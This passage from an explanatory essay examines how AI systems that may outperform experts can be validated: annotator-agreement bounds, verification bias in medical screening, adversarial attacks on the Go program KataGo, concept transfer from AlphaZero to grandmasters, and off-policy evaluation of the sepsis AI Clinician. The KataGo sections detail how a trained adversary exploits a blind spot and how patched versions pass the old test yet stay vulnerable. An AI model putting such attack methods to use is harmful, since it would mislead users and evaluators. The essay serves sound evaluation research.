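Suppose any two different annotators agree on 80% of 10,000 items, and the model agrees with the pooled label on 93%. With very many annotators, self-pairs (each annotator compared with themselves) hardly affect the mean agreement, so the ceiling on the average annotator's accuracy is √0.80, or 89.4%. The floor on the model's accuracy is 93%, so the model seems to be at least 3.6 points better than the average annotator. With only five annotators, self-pairs raise the mean agreement to (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.80)/25 = 0.84. This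 raises the ceiling to √0.84, or 91.7%, and shrinks the gap to 1.3 points.

The method also includes an allowance for chance. It subtracts an amount t from the model's agreement and adds an amount u to the annotators' mean agreement, and it chooses the two amounts to use up the whole gap:

0.93 − t = √(mean agreement + u).

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that the chance of the model's figure being too high by t or more is at most e^(−2Nt²), where N is the number of items. The same formula, with u in place of t, bounds the chance of error in the annotators' figure. The confidence that the model is better is at least one minus the sum of these two bounds. With many annotators, t and u can both be about 0.023, and the confidence is over 99.99%. With five annotators, the best choice is about 0.008 for t and 0.010 for u. The bounds are then about 28% and 13%, so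 the guaranteed confidence is only 59%.

### How well the method works

Xu, Walder and Xu first tried the method on questions whose answers they knew. They generated 100 images filled with coloured shapes and asked ten online workers which colour was the most common, then did the same for shapes. On average, the workers were right 84% of the time for colours and 54% for shapes. The ceiling on the workers' accuracy was always above their true accuracy, and the floor on the image-recognition models' accuracy was always below theirs. The better of the two models passed the test with more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes. A weaker colour model was only slightly better than the workers, and the method could not clearly show that it was better.

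They also checked the assumption behind the floor. On images where the workers' pooled shape label was wrong, the stronger model was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. Both figures satisfy the assumption, though the weaker model's does so only narrowly. The sample was also small, because the workers got only a minority of the 100 images wrong.

The researchers then applied the method to two language tasks that have no independent right answers. The first is to tell whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and the second is to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The second task had 10,000 test items and five annotators, and its proven ceiling was 90.4%. The language model SemBERT agreed with the pooled label on 91.9% of the items, and the paper reports 99.99% confidence that the model was better than the average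 annotator.

That confidence comes from a shortcut in the 2021 version of the paper, which leaves out the self-pairs when calculating the ceiling and so lowers it to 87.9%. With the proven ceiling, the same formulas give a confidence of about 70%. The best model on film reviews, which the paper certifies with up to 62% confidence, gets no guarantee. An earlier model that the paper certifies on the second task with 93% confidence fails because it falls below the proven ceiling.

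The shortcut is safe if all the annotators are equally accurate and satisfy the paper's assumption about each other, but it can go wrong if their accuracies differ. Suppose one of two annotators is always right and the other guesses on yes-or-no questions. They agree half the time, so the shortcut gives a ceiling of √0.50, or 71%, but their average accuracy is 75%. Differences that large are unusual. If five annotators' accuracies have a standard deviation of five points, the true ceiling in the earlier example is at most 89.5%, compared with the shortcut's 89.4%. A regulator could accept the shortcut if it had good evidence of how much the annotators differ in accuracy, but getting that evidence would normally require knowing the right answers.

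The assumption behind the floor is a bigger problem, especially for a model that learned from labels made by the same people or others with the same training. The image-recognition models in the shapes experiment learned from computer-generated pictures whose contents were known, so they could not have picked up the workers' mistakes. Most medical models learn from doctors' labels, so they can pick up the doctors' mistakes, and each shared mistake raises the floor.

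The method can then certify a model that is worse than the annotators. In the earlier example, many annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the model agreed with their pooled label 93% of the time. These figures are consistent with the annotators being right 85% of the time on average and the pooled label being right 90% of the time. If the model has learned all of the pooled label's mistakes, it repeats them on 10% of the items and is right only on the other 83% where it agrees with the pooled label. The method would give more than 99.99% confidence that this model, with an accuracy of 83%, was better than people with an accuracy of 85%.

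A tester could not detect this from the labels alone. Xu, Walder and Xu acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for some tasks and recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check them. The tester could also train the model on labels from one source and test it against annotators from another, which would help if the two groups don't share blind spots.

Even when the assumptions hold, the model has beaten only the average annotator, and a panel can be much more accurate. If five people are each right 89% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 99% of the time. A hospital that learned that a model was more accurate than its average radiologist would have a reason to prefer it to one radiologist reading alone, but not yet to two who discuss the difficult cases. The annotators must also be qualified for the task, because beating the average online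 worker at finding tumours would not show that a model is better than a radiologist.

### Waiting for the facts

In medicine, true labels usually come from a more invasive test or from later events. A biopsy can show whether a lump was cancer, and two years of follow-up can show whether a patient the system cleared became ill. Both methods can be wrong. For example, a biopsy needle can miss the tumour, or a pathologist can misread the tissue. But these errors have little to do with how difficult the original image was to read, so both methods can still show that a system detected something the specialists missed.

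A tester who only wants to know whether the system is better than the panel can biopsy just the cases on which they disagree. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the panel that is right 90% of the time and the system that is right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, would disagree on 140. Biopsies would show that the system was right in 95 of these and the panel in 45. The other 860 cases add equally to both totals because the two gave the same answer, so the system is ahead by 50 cases, or five percentage points. The copying system would gain no lead in this test because it never disagrees with the panel. The test does not show how accurate either one is, because the five cases in which both are wrong are among the 860 that were not biopsied.

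Hospital records rarely contain biopsy results for every patient, because doctors order biopsies only for patients they already suspect have cancer. The resulting distortion is called verification bias. Suppose radiologists screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer, and send the suspicious cases for biopsy, which confirms 80 cancers. The records count everyone else as healthy. A company then runs its software on the stored images. The software flags 95 of the 100 cancers, 78 that the radiologists found and 17 that they missed.

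| | Sensitivity in the records | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 100% (80 of 80) | 80% (80 of 100) |
| Software | 97.5% (78 of 80) | 95% (95 of 100) |

The software finds far more cancer, but it looks slightly worse than the doctors in the records, where its 17 extra discoveries appear as false alarms. This bias grows as the system improves on the doctors, because more of its correct answers are about people nobody tested.

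A prospective trial can avoid much of this by offering a biopsy to everyone flagged by either the radiologists or the software. That would confirm 97 of the 100 cancers and allow a correct comparison between the two. The other three cancers are among the thousands of people neither flagged. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes showed in 1983 how to correct for such gaps by testing some of the unflagged people and giving their results extra weight. But with three cancers among more than 9,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none, and few healthy people would volunteer for a biopsy. The IDx-DR trial did not have this difficulty because every participant could have a second set of photographs without harm.

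The usual alternative is to follow everyone for long enough, as the MASAI mammography trial did by counting cancers that appeared between screenings. This only detects disease that shows itself during the follow-up period, and many cancers never would. In 2004, Thompson and colleagues reported on 2,950 men whose blood tests for prostate cancer had stayed below the usual threshold for seven years. All of them had a biopsy at the end, and 15% had cancer. The blood test had missed these cancers when judged against biopsy, but it was probably right to miss most of them if the standard is what happens to patients, because many prostate cancers grow so slowly that the man dies of something else.

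Some of the extra cancers found in MASAI may have been cases of overdiagnosis, the detection of a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. A biopsy confirms these cancers, so a system that finds many of them will have excellent measured sensitivity, but the patients will have surgery or radiotherapy they didn't need. In South Korea, thyroid cancer diagnoses rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011 as ultrasound screening spread, while deaths from the disease hardly changed. A device that detected even smaller thyroid tumours than radiologists can would have done very well in an accuracy test while increasing overdiagnosis.

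No one can tell whether a single confirmed cancer was an overdiagnosis, because once it is treated, no one can see what it would have done. Researchers can estimate how many cancers are overdiagnosed by comparing groups. Suppose a trial assigns 50,000 people to screening with the software and 50,000 to screening without it, and doctors find 300 cancers in the first group and 250 in the second. Afterwards, both groups receive the same care. If the extra 50 cancers were dangerous ones caught early, similar cancers should turn up in the second group over the following years, and the totals should converge. If the first group is still 40 ahead ten years later, about 40 people had a diagnosis that they would not otherwise have needed in that time. A difference of 40 in groups this size could easily be due to chance, so a trial would have to be larger to rule that out.

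Measuring survival doesn't settle these arguments, because survival is counted from diagnosis. Suppose a man will die of lung cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they diagnose him at 67, he survives for three years, and if software finds the tumour at 64, he survives for six. His survival after diagnosis has doubled, but he lives no longer and spends three more years as a patient. Overdiagnosis raises average survival further, because it adds people with harmless tumours, who survive very well. A trial can avoid both errors by comparing the number of deaths among everyone assigned to each group, counted from the day they joined.

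Deaths from any one cancer are rare in a screened population, so a trial that counts them needs very many people and perhaps a decade. By then the manufacturer may have replaced the software several times. The case for the current version would depend on comparing it with the version tested in the trial, with both scored against biopsy results or a panel's judgment.

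## What have games shown about systems that beat every human?

In chess and Go, the rules determine who won as soon as the game ends, and a program can play thousands of games overnight. Testers therefore don't need a panel of experts or years of follow-up. If results alone can ever justify trust in a system that cannot be inspected, they should do so in these games.

### Ratings as evidence

Chess organisers turn results into ratings, usually with the Elo formula. The formula predicts that a player rated d points above an opponent will score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A player with a 200-point lead is expected to score 76%, and one with a 400-point lead 91%. After each game, the organisers adjust both ratings according to how far the result differed from the prediction.

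A rating is a very pure form of outcome validation because it depends only on who won. It also lets us compare players who have never met. If one program scores 91% against the best human and a newer program scores 91% against the first, the newer program is rated 800 points above the human and should score about 99% against that person.

The evidence that the Go program KataGo is better than any human is partly of this kind. An older program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, which an equally strong player would do about once in a million attempts. An early version of KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, and later versions are stronger.

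KataGo learned Go mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) set out to beat KataGo, which they say is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

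### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a strategy meant to make one particular opponent fail rather than to play well in general. Their program started with a random network and played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, which let it plan around the replies, but it had no access to the network's internal settings. Because the program would have learned little from losing every game, the researchers started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it on to stronger versions, and then to versions that used more search.

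The first adversary exploited the way Go games end, which is when both players pass in succession. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used, and won 99.9% of games against a version that used no search. After the researchers blocked KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against this repaired version of KataGo and got a different attack. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. It then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it, which usually decided the game. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game,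 often until one move before the capture.

KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary at 4,096 visits per move. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary is a terrible Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, shows one of the researchers, a novice, beating it convincingly. The test was slightly unfair to the adversary, which was planning for KataGo's replies rather than a beginner's. Even so, no set of Elo ratings can fit these results. A score of 97.3% would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, which is itself far stronger than any human, yet a novice can beat the adversary. The Elo formula assumes that a single number describes a player's strength, which works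 well for games between conventional players but not for an opponent designed to exploit one weakness.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to novices should not win any games against such opponents. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, then studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick himself. Playing online without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several more programs.

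KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. The tests that established KataGo's strength were properly run, but they consisted of games against good opponents, who don't play like the adversary because its strategy loses to anyone who sees the danger to the ring. KataGo's training games also lacked an opponent like the adversary, because KataGo always played itself.

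More ordinary games would not have revealed the weakness. If it turned one win into a loss in every 10,000 ordinary games against an equal opponent, KataGo's rating would fall by less than a tenth of a point, which no tournament could detect. An assessor who looked at the program's confidence would also have been reassured.

### Repairs that passed the old test

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring was already forming. Retrained networks soon defended well against the original adversary. A version from May 2023, using only 32 visits, lost none of its 50 games against that adversary. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the retrained networks, using about half as much computing as the first time. The adversary then won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits, using a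 slightly different form of the same trick.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers tested three defences more thoroughly. They first examined KataGo after another seven months of training on ring positions. Their own defence was to train an adversary and KataGo in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo would face many versions of the attack. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

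| Defence | Against the original adversary | Against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Never lost | Lost 65% of games at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Lost a few per cent at most | Lost 81% at 512 visits to one adversary, and 42% at 65,536 visits to another |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

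The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary for general readers, reports that the 65% in the first row fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. The adversary that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds won 4% once its opponent had 4,096 visits. But that adversary had needed less than 5% of the computing spent on the program it was attacking. KataGo's developer also added examples of the newer attacks to the training games, but another adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

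The result for the vision transformer calls for more caution, because that program was weaker than KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page from the project, rates it just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits. The result still shows that the weakness is not confined to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely cause, since playing only against itself may not lead a program to explore certain kinds of position.

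Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and a human who knows the trick can handle all of them about equally well. The retrained programs evidently learned to deal with the rings they had seen without learning the general rule. In one completely different attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version.

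Later work has mostly proposed new designs or new ways of finding faults. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, this network lost to the original adversary 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. The games came from only 24 starting positions, each played 30 times, so the result is less precise than its stated margin of three percentage points suggests. More importantly, nobody trained a new adversary against the combined network. The vision transformer of Tseng and colleagues also did well against the original adversary, but lost most of its games to a new one.

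*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which a program fails, without the need to train an adversary. Searching for faults this way should take less computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of neural networks, describes the same cycle outside games, in which researchers build a defence against one attack and others soon find a way around it.

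### The parallel with an acceptance test

Suppose a regulator had authorised KataGo with a predetermined change control plan. One planned change is to retrain the program to withstand the ring attack, and to be accepted, the retrained version must lose no more than 10% of its games against the known adversary. The May 2023 version lost none of its 50 games against that adversary, so it passes, even allowing for chance. The weakness is still there, even though the manufacturer followed the plan and the test was properly run.

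Fresh test data would solve the problem of reused test patients, but not this one. A thousand more games against the original adversary would have given the same reassuring result. The criterion measured whether the program could beat one example of an attack, but the regulator wanted to know whether it could still be led into that kind of blunder. A medical manufacturer could make the same mistake after learning that its software misses tumours close to the chest wall. Suppose it adds such cases to the training data, and the new version finds every tumour in a stored set of similar images. The software might still miss tumours in the same place with a slightly different shape.

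A criterion could instead specify how thoroughly testers must search for failures. Tseng and colleagues propose three measures of robustness, one of which is the amount of computing needed to train an adversary that wins. Under a rule based on that measure, independent testers would get a copy of each new version and a fixed amount of computing, and the update would be released only if they failed to find a reliable attack. Continuing the original adversary's training took the equivalent of about 1,150 days on a single graphics processor, or less than two weeks on a hundred. A search of that size would have found a reliable attack on the May 2023 version. A failed search would not prove that a version had no weaknesses, but a regulator would know how much effort had gone into looking for them.

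Such a search is harder in medicine. In Go, the rules determine whether the adversary has won, so it can learn from a huge number of attempts. A program that generates difficult X-rays would need someone to say whether each one shows disease. Testers can partly avoid this need by looking for contradictions, as researchers have done by finding equivalent chess positions that an engine evaluates differently.

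### Patients are not adversaries

The 97.3% figure comes from games against an opponent built to beat KataGo, so it doesn't measure how often KataGo blunders in ordinary play. People used the program for years and got excellent advice. A tumour doesn't adapt to exploit weaknesses in diagnostic software, so a regulator who rejected a device because a determined attacker could fool it might deprive thousands of patients of a better diagnosis to prevent a failure that never occurs in a clinic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, though they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

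This objection is right that a failure rate measured in Go should not be applied to a hospital. But the experiments also showed that a system can be far better than people on nearly every case and still make elementary mistakes on others, with no loss of confidence. Unusual cases arise in medicine without an attacker, because some patients have an implant, an organ on the wrong side or scars from an old operation, and because clinics replace their scanners. If one examination in 100,000 triggers such a mistake, a trial with 50,000 people in each group will probably miss it, while a national programme that reads two million examinations a year will encounter it about 20 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the device helps in the other cases and whether a clinician would notice the mistake.

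Some people also have a reason to mislead medical software. A clinic paid for each procedure could learn which changes to an image make the software recommend one, and a patient seeking a particular drug could learn which answers lead to a prescription. Neither would need access to the manufacturer's model. Pelrine learned to beat KataGo by studying records of the adversary's games, and other people have beaten programs whose code is not public. The acceptance test should include deliberate attacks if a device's inputs come from someone with a stake in the answer. Unusual patients are probably the greater concern for a device that reads scans taken by a hospital's own staff.

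### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Results can miss a serious weakness, so it would help to inspect the reasoning too. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many familiar human ideas about chess could be read from its network, even though it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people did not already have.

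For every position, AlphaZero's network computes thousands of intermediate numbers. The researchers compared these numbers along the line of play AlphaZero chose (z⁺) with those along lines it explored and rejected (z⁻). They looked for a set of weights v, most of them zero, that made the weighted sum v·z⁺ higher than v·z⁻ at every step. Each v was a candidate concept, which might correspond to something like piece activity. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

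The researchers kept a candidate concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked it. They showed that version example positions and then tested it on new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27% of the rest because those concepts fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's own. At these rates, fewer than 20 of 1,000 candidates would survive both steps.

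Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. They were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's intended continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The published scores are anonymous.

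| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the grandmasters' score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which is too small to fit the published counts; they imply at least 0.3. Chance would still produce a gain this large only about once in 50 studies at best. But there was no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have realised that the puzzles called for strange moves. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

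One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. AlphaZero attacked a knight with its bishop, provoked a pawn move in reply and then retreated the bishop to a square it could have reached at once. The detour helped because the pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster given this puzzle had moved the bishop straight to the final square and, after seeing the analysis, called AlphaZero's move "clever". On new puzzles for the same concept, this player's score rose from zero to two out of four.

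Another concept involved valuing space on the board over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero applies rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, less rigidly than people do.

This is encouraging but limited for someone who has to certify a system. Experts can learn some of the ideas behind a superhuman program's moves, including some that were new to them. But they learned these ideas from examples, and nobody has fully described any of them in words. The study also counted a puzzle as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so it tested whether people could follow the program, not whether the program was right. The method deliberately selects useful, teachable ideas, but an assessor looking for faults also needs to know about the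 bad ones.

Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo for the source of its blunder. They compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a gap in the ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but a few components differed sharply in the 26th. Retraining on ring positions had changed the same components. This was a promising clue to the cause, but the researchers knew which positions to compare only because the adversary had already beaten KataGo.

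## How can a plan be judged when experts would have acted differently?

A treatment plan is harder to judge than a diagnosis. A biopsy can show later who was right about a tumour, because the tumour is there or not whatever the radiologist decides. But no later test can show what would have happened under a plan that the doctors didn't follow. They can't try every plan on the same patient from the same starting point, the way a Go program can return to a position thousands of times and try a different move each time.

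Results also tend to come only after many decisions. Suppose a patient with a severe infection gets too much fluid on Monday, another team removes it on Tuesday, and the patient goes home three weeks later. Anyone who judges by survival will give Monday's decision credit it doesn't deserve. If the patient had died, the outcome alone would not show which of several dozen decisions was to blame.

### The AI Clinician

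In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors try to maintain blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) searched hospital records for better doses. Their program, the AI Clinician, used reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the decisions that earn the largest reward over time.

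The researchers developed the system using records from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, and a clustering program sorted the steps into 750 "states", each grouping patients in roughly similar condition. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor made 25 possible actions at each step. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.

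The program counted how often each action in each state had led to every other state, and used those counts to calculate which action in each state had the best long-run prospects. Researchers call this set of recommended actions a policy. Komorowski and colleagues left out any transition that occurred fewer than five times, to stop the program from recommending treatments that doctors had rarely tried.

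The researchers then estimated how the policy would have done in 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They used deaths in hospital because these records did not include 90-day survival. Doctors' actual treatment scored 56.9 and the AI policy scored 84.5. The policy called for less fluid than the doctors had given, and for vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Imperial College London said in a press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system had made "more reliable treatment decisions than human doctors".

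Taken literally, a score of 84.5 means that fewer than 8% of these patients would have died, since 92 survivors and eight deaths per 100 patients would average +84. In fact, 16.4% died in hospital. The estimate therefore implies that better dosing of two familiar treatments would at least halve the number of deaths. Yet the researchers report that every new treatment for the disease in the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce mortality, so there is good reason to look closely at how they calculated the score.

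### Scoring decisions that nobody made

Trying an untested policy on patients would have been dangerous, so the researchers used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would have done from records of someone else's decisions. Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same state, and doctors give 300 of them the high dose that a new policy recommends. The outcomes of the other 700 don't show how the high dose would have worked. But if the 300 were chosen at random, they are a fair sample of the 1,000, and an evaluator can count each of them about 3.3 times (1/0.3).

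With several steps, the evaluator multiplies these factors together. For a patient who passed through states s₁ to s_T and received treatments a₁ to a_T, the importance weight is

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / β(a_T|s_T)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would choose treatment a in state s, and β(a|s) is the probability that the doctors would. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards, R:

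value = (sum of w × R over all patients) / (sum of w over all patients).

If the policy always makes the same choice in a given state, π is 1 for that choice and 0 for every other. A single disagreement then makes the patient's whole weight zero, so the patient drops out of the calculation.

If doctors match the policy's choice 30% of the time, independently at each step, they will match a whole 20-step plan with a probability of 0.3²⁰, or about 3.5 in 100 billion. The chance of finding even one complete match among 79,073 admissions would be about three in a million. A match would have a weight of about 29 billion, so that patient's survival or death would decide the result.

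In practice, agreement at each step is not independent, because a patient who needs little treatment at one step usually needs little at the next. Doctors and policy can therefore agree for a long time by doing nothing. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) built a similar policy from the same Boston database and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero, and they had stayed for 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even when the policy always made the doctors' most common choice, the test could use only 167 patients.

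Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by assuming that their policy picks its preferred action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. Every record then gets some weight. But if the policy spreads the 1% evenly, a disagreement leaves the record with about 1/2,400 of the weight it would have had after an agreement on an equally common treatment. The records that agree with the policy throughout still dominate the result.

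### The critics and the reply

Three of the AI Clinician's five authors also worked on the paper by Gottesman and colleagues, which appeared a few months earlier. One useful check in that paper was to score policies that any doctor would reject. Under one standard estimator, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than both the doctors and the trained policy. It was scored only on patients who had received neither treatment, and they were the least ill.

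Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed the same pattern in the AI Clinician's published results. Its developers had built 500 versions of the model, and in most of them, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did. Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI policy benefited in a similar way, because difficult cases in which it disagreed with the doctors hardly counted towards its score. They were wrong to suggest that the weights affected how the program learned, since it learned each policy without them. But the developers did use weighted scores to choose one of the 500 policies, which would favour any policy that happened to gain from the bias.

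Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, accepted that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI policy has the same problem, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This rules out the crudest form of the bias, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. They also conceded that where the AI and the doctors differ, we can infer little about which was right.

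They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. Most of the individual doses were therefore not outlandish, but a series of such choices can still be very rare. If doctors make each choice 5% of the time, they will make three in a row in only one case in 8,000.

As simpler evidence, the original AI Clinician paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had already found that this pattern proves very little. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their trained policy, a random policy and a policy of no treatment. The three curves were similarly U-shaped, with mortality lowest near zero, and for vasopressors they could not tell the curves apart. The sickest patients receive the largest doses and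 die most often, so almost any policy that mainly recommends small doses will appear to be right.

Jeter and colleagues' attempt to rebuild the system is weaker evidence. They used data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and showed one whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their program recommended no treatment. A single patient proves little about a policy meant for thousands. Komorowski and colleagues objected that the rebuilt system was a different model trained on different patients, and that it left out the important decision of whether to start treatment at all.

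How patients are grouped into states may be a more serious weakness. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, trained a policy, and then repeated the process four times, changing only the sorting's random starting point. The new policies agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices. Using 200 groups instead of 100 reduced agreement to 14%. An assessor who certified one of these policies would have had little reason to prefer it to the others, which came from the same data and method.

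Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, tested its model of how patients change by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' treatment. In the simulation 22.5% died, the same as in the real data. This confirms that the model can reproduce what happened under treatments doctors gave. It is much weaker evidence that the model can predict the results of a long series of treatments they seldom gave, so the model can't replace a simulator based on known physical laws, like those engineers use. The developers described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective tests.

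### When to add vasopressin

Researchers can learn more from patient records by asking a narrower question. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving another vasopressor, norepinephrine. The patients had septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. Each hour, the program chose only whether to start vasopressin. The researchers trained it on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and evaluated the resulting rule on other patients, including 10,217 at 227 hospitals elsewhere.

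The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those 10,217 patients, but doctors started it in 31%. The rule also tended to start it earlier, when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. When the doctors' action in a given hour matched the rule's, the patient's odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high as when it didn't (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

This could be a real benefit of vasopressin, or it could be confounding, in which something else affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose attentive teams and overstretched teams each treat 500 patients. The attentive teams start vasopressin early in 400 patients, and the overstretched teams in 100. Suppose also that the drug has no effect, and that 30% of patients die under attentive teams and 40% under overstretched ones. Among the 500 patients who got the drug early, 160 die (32%). Among the other 500, 190 die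 (38%). The odds ratio for death is 0.77, even though the drug has no effect. Importance weights can't correct for this unless the records show which teams were attentive.

Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for many recorded differences between patients. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could still explain the whole result if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46. The records lacked the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it, and either might have an effect that large.

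The result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, weighted each part of the reward equally, or valued later rewards slightly less. In the Pittsburgh hospitals, the odds ratio was 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01) after adjustment for differences between hospitals and intensive care units.

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this timing rule, so they don't refute it. The physician Natalie Achamallah, quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The study does make a reasonable case for a randomised trial, and Kalimouttou and colleagues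 also say one must come before doctors use the rule at the bedside.

### From records to the bedside

There had been only about ten randomised trials of computerised advice in adult intensive care up to November 2025. The AI Clinician has been moving slowly towards such a trial. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study in two British hospital trusts in "shadow mode", in which the program makes recommendations but the doctors on duty don't see them. Researchers can use such a study to look for dangerous advice, but not to learn whether following the advice would help.

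Imperial College London's registry entry *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next step, a feasibility study with 64 participants in four intensive care units, meant to prepare for a large randomised trial. The study was due to run from February to June 2023. Imperial last updated the entry in February 2023, and a copy from 2026 still lists the study as "not yet enrolling".

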